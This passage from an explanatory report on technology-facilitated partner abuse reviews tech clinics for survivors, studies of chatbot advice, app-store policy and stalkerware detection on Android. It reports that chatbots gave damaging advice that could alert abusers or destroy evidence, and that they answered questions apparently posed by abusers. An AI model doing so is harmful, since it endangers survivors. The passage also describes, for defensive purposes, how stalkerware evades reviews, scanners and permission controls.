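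Connected devices cause particular difficulties because manufacturers expect several people to share them, and whoever installs one usually has the most control over it. No single system can check every device in a house the way a phone's operating system can check its apps. Stephenson and colleagues identified 21 barriers that survivors faced. One was the difficulty of proving abuse, since a thermostat rarely shows any sign that someone is using it to harass another person. Survivors who turned to car mechanics or network providers rarely got satisfactory help.

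Participants in the Cambridge study identified logs and histories as a means of surveillance. A detailed activity log could show a woman that her husband turned the heating off, but it may also show him when she came home. Turk and Hutchings name logging and access control as the two features that most need a redesign, and acknowledge that the alternatives involve trade-offs.

### What holds abusers back

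Even a determined abuser is limited by access, skill, time, attention and the help they can get from others. How much an AI agent adds to the danger depends on which of these limits it removes. The evidence that these limits matter is much stronger for some than for others.

Of the factors that shape which methods abusers choose, access has the strongest evidence. It largely determined which methods forum members recommended, and professionals in Germany mentioned the use of existing access far more often than trackers or stalkerware. In New York, abusers who lost access often turned to harassment, which suggests that losing access changes the abuse but doesn't necessarily end it. Access is also hard to cut off, and at least seven survivors said the abuser got into their accounts whatever they did, even when they opened new ones. Stephenson and colleagues found that stopping abuse through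 connected devices was nearly impossible for someone who still lived with the abuser.

Lack of skill rules out some attacks, but not the common ones. Reading a partner's messages with a known password takes no expertise, and even the most technically experienced participants in the smart-home study concentrated on simple methods. Skill matters more when an abuser knows what he wants but can't build the tool for it. Some forum members could read a partner's messages from a phone backup only because another member had written a program to make the file readable. Technical help would therefore add more to attacks of this kind than to everyday snooping.

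Abusers who lack skill or access can make up for it by using other people. Twelve participants in the New York study described abusers who recruited others to harass the target. The recruit was typically a new girlfriend who had heard a false story about the target. One abuser had relationships with two women and set them against each other on social media. Friends also helped unknowingly, because an abuser whom the target had blocked could still learn about her from their pages. Survivors found harassment by third parties especially hard to deal with because they no longer knew who was behind it.

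An abuser who needs no help from other people avoids the risk that they will refuse. He also doesn't have to pay a private investigator or confide in a friend, who may stop talking to him after learning the truth. On the forums, a few members told others to stop, and when researchers posed as abusers in 2018, support staff from at least one app company warned them against spying. Nobody has measured how often a refusal stops an abuser, and the forum threads suggest that people who ask for help are more likely to be encouraged than refused.

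The evidence on how much time abusers will put in is mixed. Someone who sends 200 texts a day and is awake for 16 hours sends one about every five minutes, so the most persistent abusers seem willing to give up much of their day. Others look for ways to save effort. A fake sex advert takes a few minutes to post and can bring strangers to the target's door every night, and people in the smart-home study preferred easy attacks. None of these researchers recorded how many hours abusers put in, or whether those with less free time do less harm, so the idea that time limits more casual abusers is only a reasonable inference.

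Attention is a separate limit on abusers, because collecting information takes much less effort than going through it. If a man hides a voice recorder in his wife's car and she drives for an hour each working day, by the weekend he has five hours of audio, probably mostly radio, to search for the one remark that matters to him. Some abusers do this work. According to the person who rebuked him, the man with the home security system had analysed "every little detail", and survivors often suspected spyware because an abuser knew specific things from their calls and messages. In these cases, the abuser found something and let it show. It is unknown how much other material abusers collect and never look at, so these studies can't show how much an abuser's boredom protects targets.

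## What do tech clinics do for survivors, and how well does it work?

At a tech clinic, trained volunteers or staff check survivors' devices and accounts and advise them, usually working with a victim-support agency. Abusers mostly use access they already have, so to stop the surveillance, a survivor has to find out which accounts and devices the abuser can reach and think about what he will do when she shuts him out. Few people can help her with both. Social workers and lawyers say they don't know enough about technology, and a phone shop that finds spyware may delete it without considering how the abuser will react.

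In *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019), Havron, Freed and colleagues worked with the New York City mayor's office that deals with domestic violence to develop a procedure for tech clinic appointments. They revised it after 14 focus groups with 56 professionals, including social workers, police officers and lawyers, and then tried it for six months with 44 survivors.

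### One appointment, step by step

A survivor, whom the clinic calls a client, needs a referral from a case worker or lawyer, so that someone who knows her history can help her decide what to do about the results. She brings any devices she wants checked to a private room at a Family Justice Center, one of the city's five centres for survivors. Two or three consultants spend between half an hour and two hours with her.

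Clinic consultants begin by asking the survivor what worries her most, and let her lead the conversation. They use a questionnaire to check for anything she hasn't raised, such as whether the abuser could guess her passwords, who owns her phone and pays for the plan, and whether her children take devices when they visit him. Havron and colleagues added five questions about children's devices after professionals stressed the subject, and in several cases the abuser had probably gained access through a child's device.

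Next, the consultants draw a map of how the survivor's devices, accounts and family connect, which they call a technograph. Suppose a woman has bought a new phone and changed her Apple password, but her son's tablet, a present from his father, can still receive her login codes. Consultants who inspected only her phone could easily miss this. On the map, one line runs from the father to the tablet and another from the tablet to her account.

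The consultants then connect her phones and tablets by cable to a laptop running ISDi (IPV Spyware Discovery). The program lists every installed app, including those that don't appear on the phone's screen, and puts the most suspicious at the top. To rank them, it checks each app against a list of more than 5,000 Android and 500 iPhone apps, looks for words such as "spy" or "track" in the name, and marks Android apps that came from outside the official store. It also checks whether someone has rooted an Android device or jailbroken an iPhone, which means removing its built-in restrictions, because this allows more powerful spyware.

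A scan that alerted the abuser would defeat its purpose, so the researchers ran ISDi on phones with six different spyware apps and checked what an abuser would see. Five apps gave no sign of the scan. The sixth could show the abuser that someone had connected the phone to a USB device, but not why.

ISDi can't detect whether Google Maps is sharing a survivor's location with the wrong person, because that depends on whom she wants to share it with. The consultants therefore check the settings of her important accounts by hand, using written guides to common services. They sit beside her, open the page that lists the devices signed in to each account, and ask which devices are hers.

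### What the consultants found

The 44 clients brought 105 devices, and the consultants found a problem for 23 of the clients (52%). Fourteen clients had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess. Twelve had accounts logged in on a device they didn't recognise or identified as the abuser's. Four still shared a phone plan with the abuser or had one that the abuser paid for. Some clients had more than one of these problems.

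Spyware was rare by comparison. The consultants found possible spyware for three clients: an app that turned a phone into a home surveillance camera, and browser extensions on two laptops. ISDi flagged 79 apps across 75 devices, but 18 were false alarms and 60 were dual-use apps that the client knew about, which left only the camera app. ISDi also identified one rooted tablet. Its owner, who was living in a shelter, brought it wrapped in tinfoil because her abuser had bought it and set it up, and she feared he was using it to track her. She decided not to take it back to the shelter.

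These proportions may differ for women who still live with their abusers. All but one of the clients had left, and most had since reset or replaced their devices, which would usually remove spyware. The clients had also sought help because they were worried about technology, so the 52% can't be generalized to all survivors.

*Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analyses the conversations with 31 clients from the same trial and shows why the consultants' questions matter at least as much as the scan. In a case typical of several clients, a woman kept changing her password and the abuser kept getting back in, so she suspected spyware. The scan found none. When the consultants asked how she remembered her passwords, they learned that she saved each new one in a file that her phone copied to a cloud account, which he could probably open.

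Most of the findings are only probable, because the consultants rarely had proof. A password based on a child's birthday, for example, explains how an abuser could have got in, but it doesn't prove that he did. The consultants also had no independent way to check the cases in which they found nothing. Nineteen clients left with no problem found, many of them visibly relieved, and some of that relief may have been misplaced. The consultants could not explain what two other clients were experiencing, even after further research. One client told them that finding nothing "doesn't make my experience any less real".

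### Before she changes anything

When the consultants find a problem, they explain it and often leave it in place until the client has talked to her case worker. According to Freed and colleagues, safety planning usually covers what the abuser will notice if she makes a change, what information he will lose, and how he is likely to react. Suppose a woman wants to remove a tracking app from her phone. She might say that he will notice the same evening, that he will no longer know when she visits her sister, and that the last time he lost track of her he drove to her sister's house. She may still decide to remove the app, but perhaps not until her sister is away or she has somewhere else to stay.

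Leaving spyware on a device is sometimes the safest choice. A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that in some cases "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on", while in others the survivor should remove it immediately. Deleting an app also destroys evidence that a survivor may need for a protection order or a custody case, so the consultants suggest that she or her lawyer photograph whatever they find before she changes anything.

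Even this sound advice can backfire. One client saw an unfamiliar login on her iCloud account, presumed it was her abuser, and took a screenshot. Her phone copied its pictures to that same account, so he could have seen the screenshot and learned that she had noticed the login. The consultants suggested that she delete it from both her photos and the recently deleted folder. Taking a photo of the screen with someone else's phone would have preserved the evidence without alerting him.

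The client makes the final decision, even if the consultants disagree. One woman was tired of living as she was and did not want to wait for her case worker before making changes. She said she would call the police if her abuser reacted, and the consultants helped her make the changes that day. Another refused to open a new iCloud account because she would have lost hundreds of dollars' worth of music, although her abuser had full access to the old account through her child's iPad.

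### By phone, and for longer than an hour

When the pandemic closed the Family Justice Centers in March 2020, the New York clinic moved its appointments to the phone. Tseng, Freed and colleagues studied 24 of these calls, with 23 women, in *A Digital Safety Dilemma* (2021). They also held focus groups with seven consultants, four of whom co-wrote the paper.

The calls were audio-only, and nobody gave a name. The clinic asked each client to call from a safe place, on a device the abuser had never handled. Some clients couldn't be sure their device was safe, and the consultants went ahead if the client agreed. The consultants could no longer scan devices, so clients read out the names of their apps. Simple steps took a long time. In one call, a consultant who used a Mac struggled to describe the Settings button on a client's Windows laptop, and in another, a woman trying to type her password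 apologised for her shaking hands. Five of the 24 calls were interrupted, for example by a child coming in. In person, a team could check as many as seven devices, but by phone they usually managed one.

When the lockdown moved consultations to the phone, consultants could no longer use the scanner, but this probably mattered less than they feared. In the earlier trial, the scanner had found one suspicious app and one rooted tablet, while questions and account checks, which still work by phone, had uncovered far more. Safety planning may have suffered more, because support workers were at home and harder to reach. At the centres, a consultant who found something alarming could fetch one from down the hall. Phone consultations did help clients learn to check their own settings, because they had to do it themselves.

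A single anonymous one-hour appointment, whether in person or by phone, worked poorly for many clients. Consultants often ran out of time, and returning clients might have to explain everything again to someone new. *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence* (Tseng, Sabet and colleagues, 2022) describes how the clinic tried assigning each client one consultant instead, who stayed in touch by phone, text and email, using a number and address that did not reveal the consultant's real name. This also made the clinic accessible to women who couldn't find an hour alone for a call.

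The researchers analysed 62 cases from an eight-month trial of this arrangement and interviewed 18 professionals and seven consultants. They concluded that the new service was helpful and necessary but created new difficulties. Consultants had to work out how to contact clients safely, how far to tailor the service to each client while keeping common standards, and where to set limits now that clients could write to them at any time.

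### The clinics, their volunteers and the risks

There are very few tech clinics. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, a study mainly about chatbots, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) knew of only three in the United States: in New York, Seattle, and Madison, Wisconsin. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) mention another, Mavs ETA, in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*.

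The New York clinic, now called the Clinic to End Tech Abuse, opened in October 2018 and saw 144 clients in person before the pandemic, about eight a month. It handled the 62 cases in the later trial at about the same rate. At that point, the clinic had about 30 volunteers, including students, academics, computer professionals and lawyers, and accepted referrals from across a city of 8.8 million people.

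The Seattle clinic, known as TECC (for technology-enabled coercive control), relies on volunteer technology professionals. Rahul Chatterjee, who led the 2018 study of spyware apps, helped create the New York clinic and later started the one in Madison. According to L&S Magazine, a University of Wisconsin–Madison publication, students staffed the Madison clinic in 2023, many of them as volunteers. Clients reach it through a local domestic abuse service or another partner organisation, and an advocate must be in the room. In some cases, the students change nothing on the phone and leave no sign that they scanned it. On Wisconsin's *Detecting and Preventing Digital Abuse* reported in 2025 that volunteers at the Madison clinic had discovered that some abusers were using automation recipes.

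Clients in New York pay nothing, but each one takes a lot of volunteer time. For a remote appointment, two consultants spent an hour on the call and met for 15 to 30 minutes before it and again after it. Follow-up work, such as writing instructions for the client, added two or three hours. The total was five to seven volunteer hours per client, not counting scheduling, which took many hours a week during the original trial. ISDi's list of apps and the guides to account settings also need regular updates. A clinic could shorten the queue by training case workers to decide who needs a specialist. Case workers marked most of their requests to the New York team as urgent, but Freed and colleagues thought only about half needed a fast response.

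Visiting a clinic carries some risk for the client. Every client in Freed and colleagues' study unlocked her devices and handed them over without hesitation, so a dishonest consultant could do great harm. Clinics therefore have to make sure that abusers don't sign up as volunteers. A leaflet a client takes home could show her abuser where she has been. Havron and colleagues warn that an abuser's lawyers might demand a clinic's written notes in court, though they considered this unlikely in their trial because they did not record clients' names.

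Volunteers could be in danger if spyware on a client's phone records the appointment and the abuser then comes after them. At the New York centres, they gave only their first names. The work is also distressing, so they met after appointments to talk about it, and a case worker was available to support them. Consultants told Tseng and colleagues that during the lockdown they had lost their usual ways of coping, such as exercise and seeing friends, while they listened to accounts of isolation and fear.

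### Are clients safer afterwards?

The New York trial did not establish whether the consultations reduce unwanted access to clients' accounts or improve their lives in the longer term, which Havron and colleagues left to future research. Freed and colleagues did not survey clients afterwards, to protect their privacy. They inferred that clients valued the help because clients expressed thanks and asked for further appointments, but that does not necessarily mean the clients were safer. In the continuing-care study, three years later, how to define and measure the clinic's impact was still an open question.

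There is a little evidence about whether taking part harms clients. Havron and colleagues stayed in contact with the heads of the Family Justice Centers and had no indication that an abuser had punished a client for taking part. This is mildly reassuring, but a client who was punished might not have told anyone. The advice also did not solve the problem in at least one case. A client changed her passwords several times after her appointment but kept seeing suspicious logins, and her case worker wrote to the consultants to ask how that was possible.

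The clinics find access that survivors didn't know about, and they can often plausibly explain how the abuser knows what he knows. It is much less certain that closing off that access reduces the abuse, since an abuser who loses it may start harassing the survivor instead. A good follow-up study would therefore have to measure threats, stalking and violence as well as logins. It could compare clients with women still waiting for an appointment, provided that nobody in urgent need had to wait for the sake of the research. Follow-up is difficult when clients are anonymous, because the clinic can contact them only through their case workers. It is easier under the continuing-care model, because each consultant already has a safe way to reach the client.

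### What chatbots tell survivors

There are so few clinics that most survivors will look for help elsewhere, and some organisations already direct them to chatbots. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, a chatbot built for survivors. Prakash and colleagues tested Ruth and a similar chatbot, Aimee, along with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers gathered questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. Of these, 139 came from the survivor's side, and the rest looked as if an abuser might have asked them. The researchers told the two general models to act as an advocate and technology expert who puts the survivor's safety first. Two researchers checked the answers against advice from support organisations and product documentation. They rated all 139 of GPT-4o's answers to survivors' questions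 and 43 from each of the other models.

They found problems with the accuracy, completeness or safety of 86% of the answers (the paper's introduction gives 81%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee had the highest, at 74%. Neither chatbot built for survivors did better than the general-purpose ones.

Some of the advice was useless. The models suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't fix, such as spyware already on the phone. They told people facing online harassment, including a woman whose ex had posted a pornographic video of her, to change their passwords. Five answers mentioned GPS jammers, which are illegal in the United States, or apps that fake a phone's location.

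The safety ratings sound worse than this, but they mostly reflect missing warnings, so a technically correct answer could still count as unsafe. Answers most often failed to tell the survivor to avoid alerting the abuser while she collected evidence (88 times) or to mention that a change could make him escalate (80 times).

The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse to rate answers from the four models. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. They were most confident about Aimee, the chatbot with the highest share of unsafe answers. Their ratings were no higher for answers that the experts considered perfect, although there were only 22 of those, too few to rule out a difference. Many participants noticed the danger of escalation, which came up 72 times in their comments. One pointed out that getting her own phone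 plan would lead to an argument about why she wanted it, since her spouse paid the bills. Others found the answers overwhelming, including a 692-word answer from Ruth.

All four models also answered some questions that seemed to come from abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them, which is alarming for products built to help survivors. But the experts appear to have rated only six such questions for each, so the exact proportion is unreliable.

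### Correct advice in the wrong situation

A survivor who doesn't use a chatbot will probably search the web or ask on a forum, so it is fairer to compare chatbots with those than with a clinic. Tabassum and colleagues published such a comparison in July 2026. They extracted 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, where some people are dealing with strangers rather than partners. They searched Google for each question and read the replies to the original posts. In September 2025 they also put 50 of the questions to five chatbots: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and HopeChat.

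Two researchers compared the advice for those 50 questions with reference answers drawn from official documentation and clinic materials. They called advice damaging if it could put the person in more danger or destroy evidence.

| Rating of the advice | 236 relevant web pages | 30 relevant Reddit threads | 250 chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 7.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Correct but incomplete | 48.1% | 63.3% | 44.8% |
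| Damaging | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Contradicts the reference answer | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| No technical advice on the question | 25.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% |

Much of the damaging advice would be sensible for someone with an ordinary security problem. Web pages and forum users recommended resetting a phone, removing spyware or deleting an account, without mentioning evidence or how the abuser might respond. One web page told readers to delete a harasser's voicemails. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, but did not mention that this would also let him get in touch again.

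Tabassum and colleagues also give the example of destroying a GPS tracker. Suppose a woman finds one under her car, reads advice to get rid of it, and smashes it in her driveway. This stops the tracking, but the last location her ex-husband receives is her home, he can guess that she found the tracker, and she no longer has it to show the police. A case worker might have suggested that she photograph it where it was and talk to the police before moving it.

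The table doesn't show that chatbots are worse than forums. The Reddit figure comes from only four threads, and the web and Reddit columns leave out irrelevant results, while the chatbot column includes every answer. An answer was also counted in that row if it contained even one damaging recommendation, however good the rest was. The chatbots' damaging advice may still be more dangerous, because it is easier to follow. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gave concrete steps in 46% to 88% of their answers, compared with 11% of the relevant web pages.

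The second study's lower figure also doesn't show that the newer chatbots were safer, because it mostly counted harmful recommendations, while the first study counted missing warnings as unsafe. Companies have released much stronger models since both teams collected the chatbots' answers. Those models probably make fewer technical mistakes, but more technical knowledge wouldn't let them predict whether a particular man will turn violent when he loses access.

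A chatbot could ask about that, but neither study gave one much chance to, because both teams judged a single reply to a single question. Ruth and Aimee began with questions, so Prakash and colleagues added text to the prompts to skip those questions and give all four models the same test. This made the comparison fair but removed the part of the conversation most like a consultation. It would be worth testing a chatbot that first asks whether the abuser can see the device the survivor is using, what he would notice and what he did last time, and only then discusses changes. Tabassum and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbots separate low-risk steps from those that an abuser might notice or the survivor can't undo, and explain the consequences first.

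Even if a chatbot asked all the right questions, it couldn't check whether the abuser is in the next room, as a clinic can, and its record of the conversation may sit in an account that the abuser can open. For now, case workers can probably use one more safely than survivors can. Freed and colleagues describe professionals who, before the clinic existed, searched the internet for answers to clients' technical problems. A chatbot could explain a setting or a login more clearly than a search would, and the case worker could then discuss with the client whether it is safe to change it.

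## Have app stores, antivirus tools and phone operating systems stopped stalkerware?

Google, Apple and the antivirus companies have pushed most openly sold stalkerware out of the official app stores and made it easier to detect, but they have not stopped it. An abuser can still download it from a vendor's website and, if he has the target's phone, approve any permissions the app requests.

In *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues at Google write that stalkerware on Android still affects approximately 1.5 million people a year. They don't explain how they reached this number, which is almost 50 times Kaspersky's count for 2023. The gap is not surprising, because Google can see far more phones than Kaspersky can.

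### Banning it from the store

According to Kleidermacher and colleagues, Google Play has banned stalkerware since 2008 under its general rules on malware. Google spelled out the ban in 2016, calling the apps "commercial spyware". In 2020 it changed the name to "stalkerware" and stopped vendors from promoting the apps through its advertising products.

Google defines stalkerware as code that collects or sends personal data from a device without adequate notice or consent and shows no persistent notification. Google's policy allows monitoring apps only if developers design and market them exclusively for parents or for managing a business. Even those apps must not track a spouse, whether or not the spouse has agreed. Dual-use apps must show a persistent notification and a recognisable icon. Their developers must not promote them for spying or link to a version outside the store that breaks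 the rules.

These rules depend heavily on how a developer describes an app, and descriptions are easy to change. Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, avoided relying on descriptions by searching for apps that tended to be on the same phones as known spyware. They used anonymised records from the antivirus company Norton, covering over 50 million Android devices.

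Their program, CreepRank, started by giving 18 known surveillance apps a score of 1 and every other app a score of 0. It then gave each device the score of its highest-scoring app, and each app the average score of the devices it was on. It repeated these last two steps until the scores settled.

A rare app could score highly by chance if its only user also had spyware. To prevent this, CreepRank treated every app as if it were also on about 185 harmless devices. With this correction, an app on a single device that also had spyware would score about 0.006 instead of 1. An app on 1,000 devices, half of them with spyware, would still score 0.42.

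The researchers examined the 1,000 top-ranked apps and judged that 857 had a clear use in attacking other people or defending against attacks. The largest group, 372 apps, was for surveillance. Other apps sent thousands of texts to one number or faked messages from someone else, and some only pretended to track people. One reviewer, who had a restraining order against an abusive ex, described entering his number in one of these fake trackers, which showed him a block away. Police searched the area before the reviewer realised the app was a prank.

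Roundy and colleagues reported 1,095 apps to Google, which removed 813 of them, about three-quarters, for breaking its rules. The researchers warned that new apps tend to replace the ones Google removes. Some developers of apps that bombard people with texts had started calling them "text repeaters", which made them harder for abusers to find but also harder for Google to police. Another app, "Family Locator for Android", was previously called "GirlFriend Cell Tracker".

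The market was already changing quickly before these removals. When the researchers ran CreepRank on data from May 2018 to May 2019, only 110 of the top 1,000 apps had also been on the 2017 list. Some of this turnover may come from the method, because the researchers started the new run with 50 apps instead of the original 18, which had become less popular. The number of surveillance apps in the top 1,000 rose from 372 to 445, but the number that tracked location fell by almost half. WhatsApp's security changes seem to have helped limit spying, since many new apps for monitoring WhatsApp could report little more than when someone used it.

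Almansoori and colleagues' later searches, which found many removed apps still available in unofficial stores, also suggest that removal has a limited effect.

The advertising ban is harder to judge, because Kleidermacher and colleagues don't say how many adverts Google has blocked or how many came back. The ban also doesn't cover what vendors say on their own websites. In June 2024, almost four years after the ban, 16 of the 20 sideloaded parental-control apps that Maier and colleagues studied had websites among the 500,000 most popular, and four were in the top 100,000. Many of the visitors were presumably parents, but one vendor called its product the "best cheating app" and promoted it to people who suspected their partner of cheating.

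Kleidermacher and colleagues acknowledge that the stalkerware business moved off Google Play after Google's early crackdown. The ban still helps somewhat, because an abuser who looks only in the store should find only apps that tell the target they are being monitored. It does much less to stop someone willing to search the web for a few more minutes.

### A spy app that passed Apple's review

Most iPhone apps come from Apple's own store, so iPhone users depend heavily on Apple to review each app properly. On 30 November 2026, the Italian digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno reported that a piece of commercial spyware had passed that review. The group's *UltraMob* (2026) describes the app, MySupport, which was presented as a way for people in Italy to check their mobile coverage.

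*Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the app was on the store for six months and had fewer than 5,000 downloads. Its developer released 11 versions between April and September, so Apple had several chances to notice the problem. *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple's App Store for Months* (Heer, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that Apple removed the app only after researchers raised the alarm.

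MySupport probably did not spy on most people who downloaded it. The surveillance features became active only after someone ran a separate automation recipe and entered a code in the app. The spyware could then turn on the microphone, track the phone's location and copy photos. Osservatorio Nessuno suspects that the operators gave the code only to people they wanted to watch. A reviewer without the code would have seen an app for checking phone masts.

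Osservatorio Nessuno traced part of UltraMob's infrastructure to Robco, an Italian company that makes spyware for government clients, and found that the operators lured people with fake support pages for Italian mobile networks. UltraMob has no known link to partner surveillance, but a stalkerware vendor could hide its app's features from reviewers in the same way. An abuser wouldn't need a fake support page, since he could activate the app himself while he had the phone.

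As Heer points out, outsiders can't tell how unusual UltraMob is. Apple says it evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features, so its reviewers do catch some apps of this kind.

### Can antivirus software find it?

Antivirus products have improved since 2018, when none of the 40 apps that Chatterjee and colleagues tested was adequate. The Austrian testing lab AV-Comparatives tested ten Android and ten Windows products in November 2019 and again in May 2020 for its *Stalkerware Test 2020* (2020). In the November round, the Android products detected between 30% and 95% of the stalkerware and the best Windows products only 70%, according to SoS-VO's *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products*. In the lab's 2021 Android test, according to EFF, one product detected all the stalkerware and the next best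 detected 80% to 85%.

The latest results come from *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), which AV-Comparatives carried out with EFF. The testers bought 17 popular stalkerware apps and installed them, one at a time, on a Samsung phone running Android 15. They followed each vendor's instructions, granted every permission and hid the app where the vendor suggested it. They then scanned for it up to three times with each of 13 security products.

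Malwarebytes detected all 17 apps, and Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky and McAfee each missed one. Eight of the 13 products found at least 15. Trend Micro and Google Play Protect found the fewest, with ten and nine. Play Protect's result matters most because the scanner is built into Android and may be the only one a target has.

The best products have probably improved since 2021, but small differences between them mean little because, with only 17 apps tested, each detection changes a product's score by about six percentage points. The lab also chose popular apps, which security companies are more likely to know about. The products and stalkerware varied between tests, and Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) notes that the 2025 test included slightly fewer stalkerware apps than the 2020 and 2021 tests.

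Antivirus tools did worse on a much larger collection. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, studied 8,421 Android stalkerware samples that the Coalition had collected up to December 2022. They used VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. On average, 29% of about 61 engines flagged a sample, and the share ranged from 1% to 85%.

This is compatible with the 2025 results, because the average includes weak engines, while AV-Comparatives tested well-known mobile products against apps in current use. Almost every sample that VirusTotal could analyse was flagged by at least one engine, so the information needed to detect stalkerware usually exists. But a target is likely to have only one antivirus product, and her chances of detecting the stalkerware depend on which one.

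Having a security product on the phone also doesn't necessarily keep someone from installing spyware. Roundy and colleagues looked at about 164,000 devices that had both Norton's app and an app capable of thorough surveillance. Norton's app was installed first on roughly 142,000 of them. This isn't a fair test of Norton's warnings, because the company began warning about many of these apps only after the study, and some of the phones may have belonged to abusers.

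These detection rates don't cover ordinary dual-use apps. An app's code doesn't show whether the person it tracks has agreed. If a scanner flagged every app that could share a location, it would alarm millions of people who had chosen to use one, and they would probably learn to ignore the warning.

Google has proposed a way to warn people about monitoring apps without guessing why someone installed them. Since 2023, it has asked developers on Google Play to declare whether their app is a monitoring tool. Kleidermacher and colleagues suggest that Android could use this label to show a notice in the phone's safety settings for as long as the app is active. The label wouldn't help with sideloaded apps, since their vendors have no reason to declare anything.

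### Warn, disable or remove?

Because deleting stalkerware can endanger the target and destroy evidence, a product that detects it must also avoid making the situation worse.

None of the 13 products in the 2025 test removed stalkerware automatically, but most recommended removing it immediately, and only Kaspersky's warned that removal might have consequences. Many alerts used general phrases such as "Threat detected", so a woman who saw one wouldn't know that somebody was reading her messages. Every product displayed its alert on the phone itself, so if the stalkerware was copying her screen or notifications, the abuser could see the alert too.

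Kleidermacher and colleagues write that Play Protect warns users about stalkerware and turns it off, but that uninstalling it is not necessarily the goal. Domestic abuse support groups told them that targets often already know about the app but are afraid to remove it, and that some abusers deliberately reveal it as part of the abuse.

A warning leaves the app running, so the abuser may notice nothing while the target works out what to do. Disabling the app stops the surveillance but leaves the app on the phone, where a consultant or the police may be able to examine it. But the abuser will probably notice that he has stopped receiving data. A man who checks his girlfriend's location every evening may be as angry when Play Protect disables his app as if she had deleted it herself. Disabling an app rather than removing it therefore does more to preserve evidence than to keep the target safe.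 Google's account doesn't report what happened to people after Play Protect turned off an app.

Warnings are also hard to time. Roundy and colleagues point out that if a product warns immediately, the abuser may see the warning, dismiss it and switch off the scanner. If it waits until the owner probably has the phone back, the abuser has longer to watch the owner. The product would still need to explain the risk of removing the stalkerware.

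Google's staff propose sending warnings somewhere the stalkerware can't suppress them, such as a smartwatch, a computer or a banner in Gmail. Gmail already shows users such warnings when it believes a government is attacking their account. This could work well for a woman whose abuser can reach only her phone. It would be risky if he also reads her email, since he could see the banner and realize that she might soon find out about the stalkerware. The monthly emails that Google Maps sends to remind people they are sharing their location have the same weakness.

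### What stalkerware can do after a decade of new permissions

Phone makers can also try to limit what installed apps can do. Since 2015, successive versions of Android have restricted what apps can do in the background and given users more control over location, call records, cameras and microphones. Jadhav and colleagues tested whether these changes weakened stalkerware.

The researchers extracted each sample's code and looked for permissions and function calls associated with particular kinds of monitoring. To check this method, they used another tool to trace the flow of data through 50 apps and ran newer apps on simulated phones. The results were similar, but searching the code can't prove that every feature works.

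| What the code is written to do | Share of 8,421 samples |
|---|---|
| Track location | 90.7% |
| Read text messages | 70.4% |
| Read the call log | 53.8% |
| Take screenshots | 43.2% |
| Read calendar events | 41.8% |
| Take photos with the phone's camera | 35.4% |
| Read picture and video messages | 35.1% |
| Record phone calls | 28.9% |
| Record nearby sound | 25.7% |
| Read contacts | 15.0% |
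| Detect when the phone enters or leaves a chosen area | 12.0% |
| Log keystrokes | 7.1% |

These are percentages of the 8,421 samples, which came from 3,143 apps because different versions of one app count separately. Some capabilities were much rarer in these samples than among the leading products. For example, 15% of samples read contacts, while all 14 of the apps that Liu and colleagues analyzed did. An abuser who pays for a popular product will probably get more capabilities than the typical sample offers.

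To see whether Android's changes had worked, the researchers compared samples designed for different versions of Android. No monitoring capability disappeared from apps made for later versions, as it should have if a new restriction had blocked it. For example, Android 11 narrowed apps' access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples designed for that version or later still logged calls.

That is 41%, compared with 54% in the whole collection, so Android's changes may have had a modest effect. The evidence is limited for the newest systems, because only 44 samples were designed for Android 12 or 13. Developers could avoid some new limits by declaring that an app was made for an older version. The comparison still supports the claim that the changes did not eliminate any of these capabilities.

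Stalkerware vendors clearly noticed the changes. Later versions of some apps gave the person installing them longer instructions on how to grant permissions and keep the app running. Jadhav and colleagues also found 765 samples that served only as installation guides for other apps. Google Play Protect did not flag these guides because they requested no permissions.

### Why permissions fail when the abuser has the phone

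Android's permission requests protect people only if they answer the requests themselves, and the abuser usually answers them when installing stalkerware. More requests, or more detailed ones, slow him down, but he still answers them all, and the target may never learn that they appeared. He can also turn off other protections before he returns the phone. About 44% of the stalkerware samples included instructions to make sure the phone was rooted, and 32% requested administrator rights, which make an app harder to remove.

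Android also revokes permissions from apps that nobody has opened for a few months. Kleidermacher and colleagues say this makes stalkerware "useless", even when it runs constantly in the background. But the safeguard depends on settings that the abuser controls when installing the app. The abuser can exempt the app from many background limits, and vendors explain how.

Google's paper overstates the effect of two other changes. It reports that Android 10 made it impossible for stalkerware to hide its icon, and that phasing out an old form of administrator access in Android 9 prevented stalkerware from gaining special privileges. In 2025, however, AV-Comparatives' testers hid icons and granted administrator rights on a phone running Android 15. Google may have made it harder for an app to do these things by itself, but a person holding the phone could still do them.

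Some of the remaining openings are difficult for Google to close. Stalkerware uses accessibility services, which let an app read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. In Google's survey of smartphone users, 78% in Kenya and 77% in Nigeria used accessibility features, compared with 9% in Japan and 7% in Germany. Many of these users only wanted larger text or voice input, but a blanket restriction would also affect people who need an app to read the screen aloud. Google also keeps older functions working so that updates don't break existing apps, which helps old stalkerware too.

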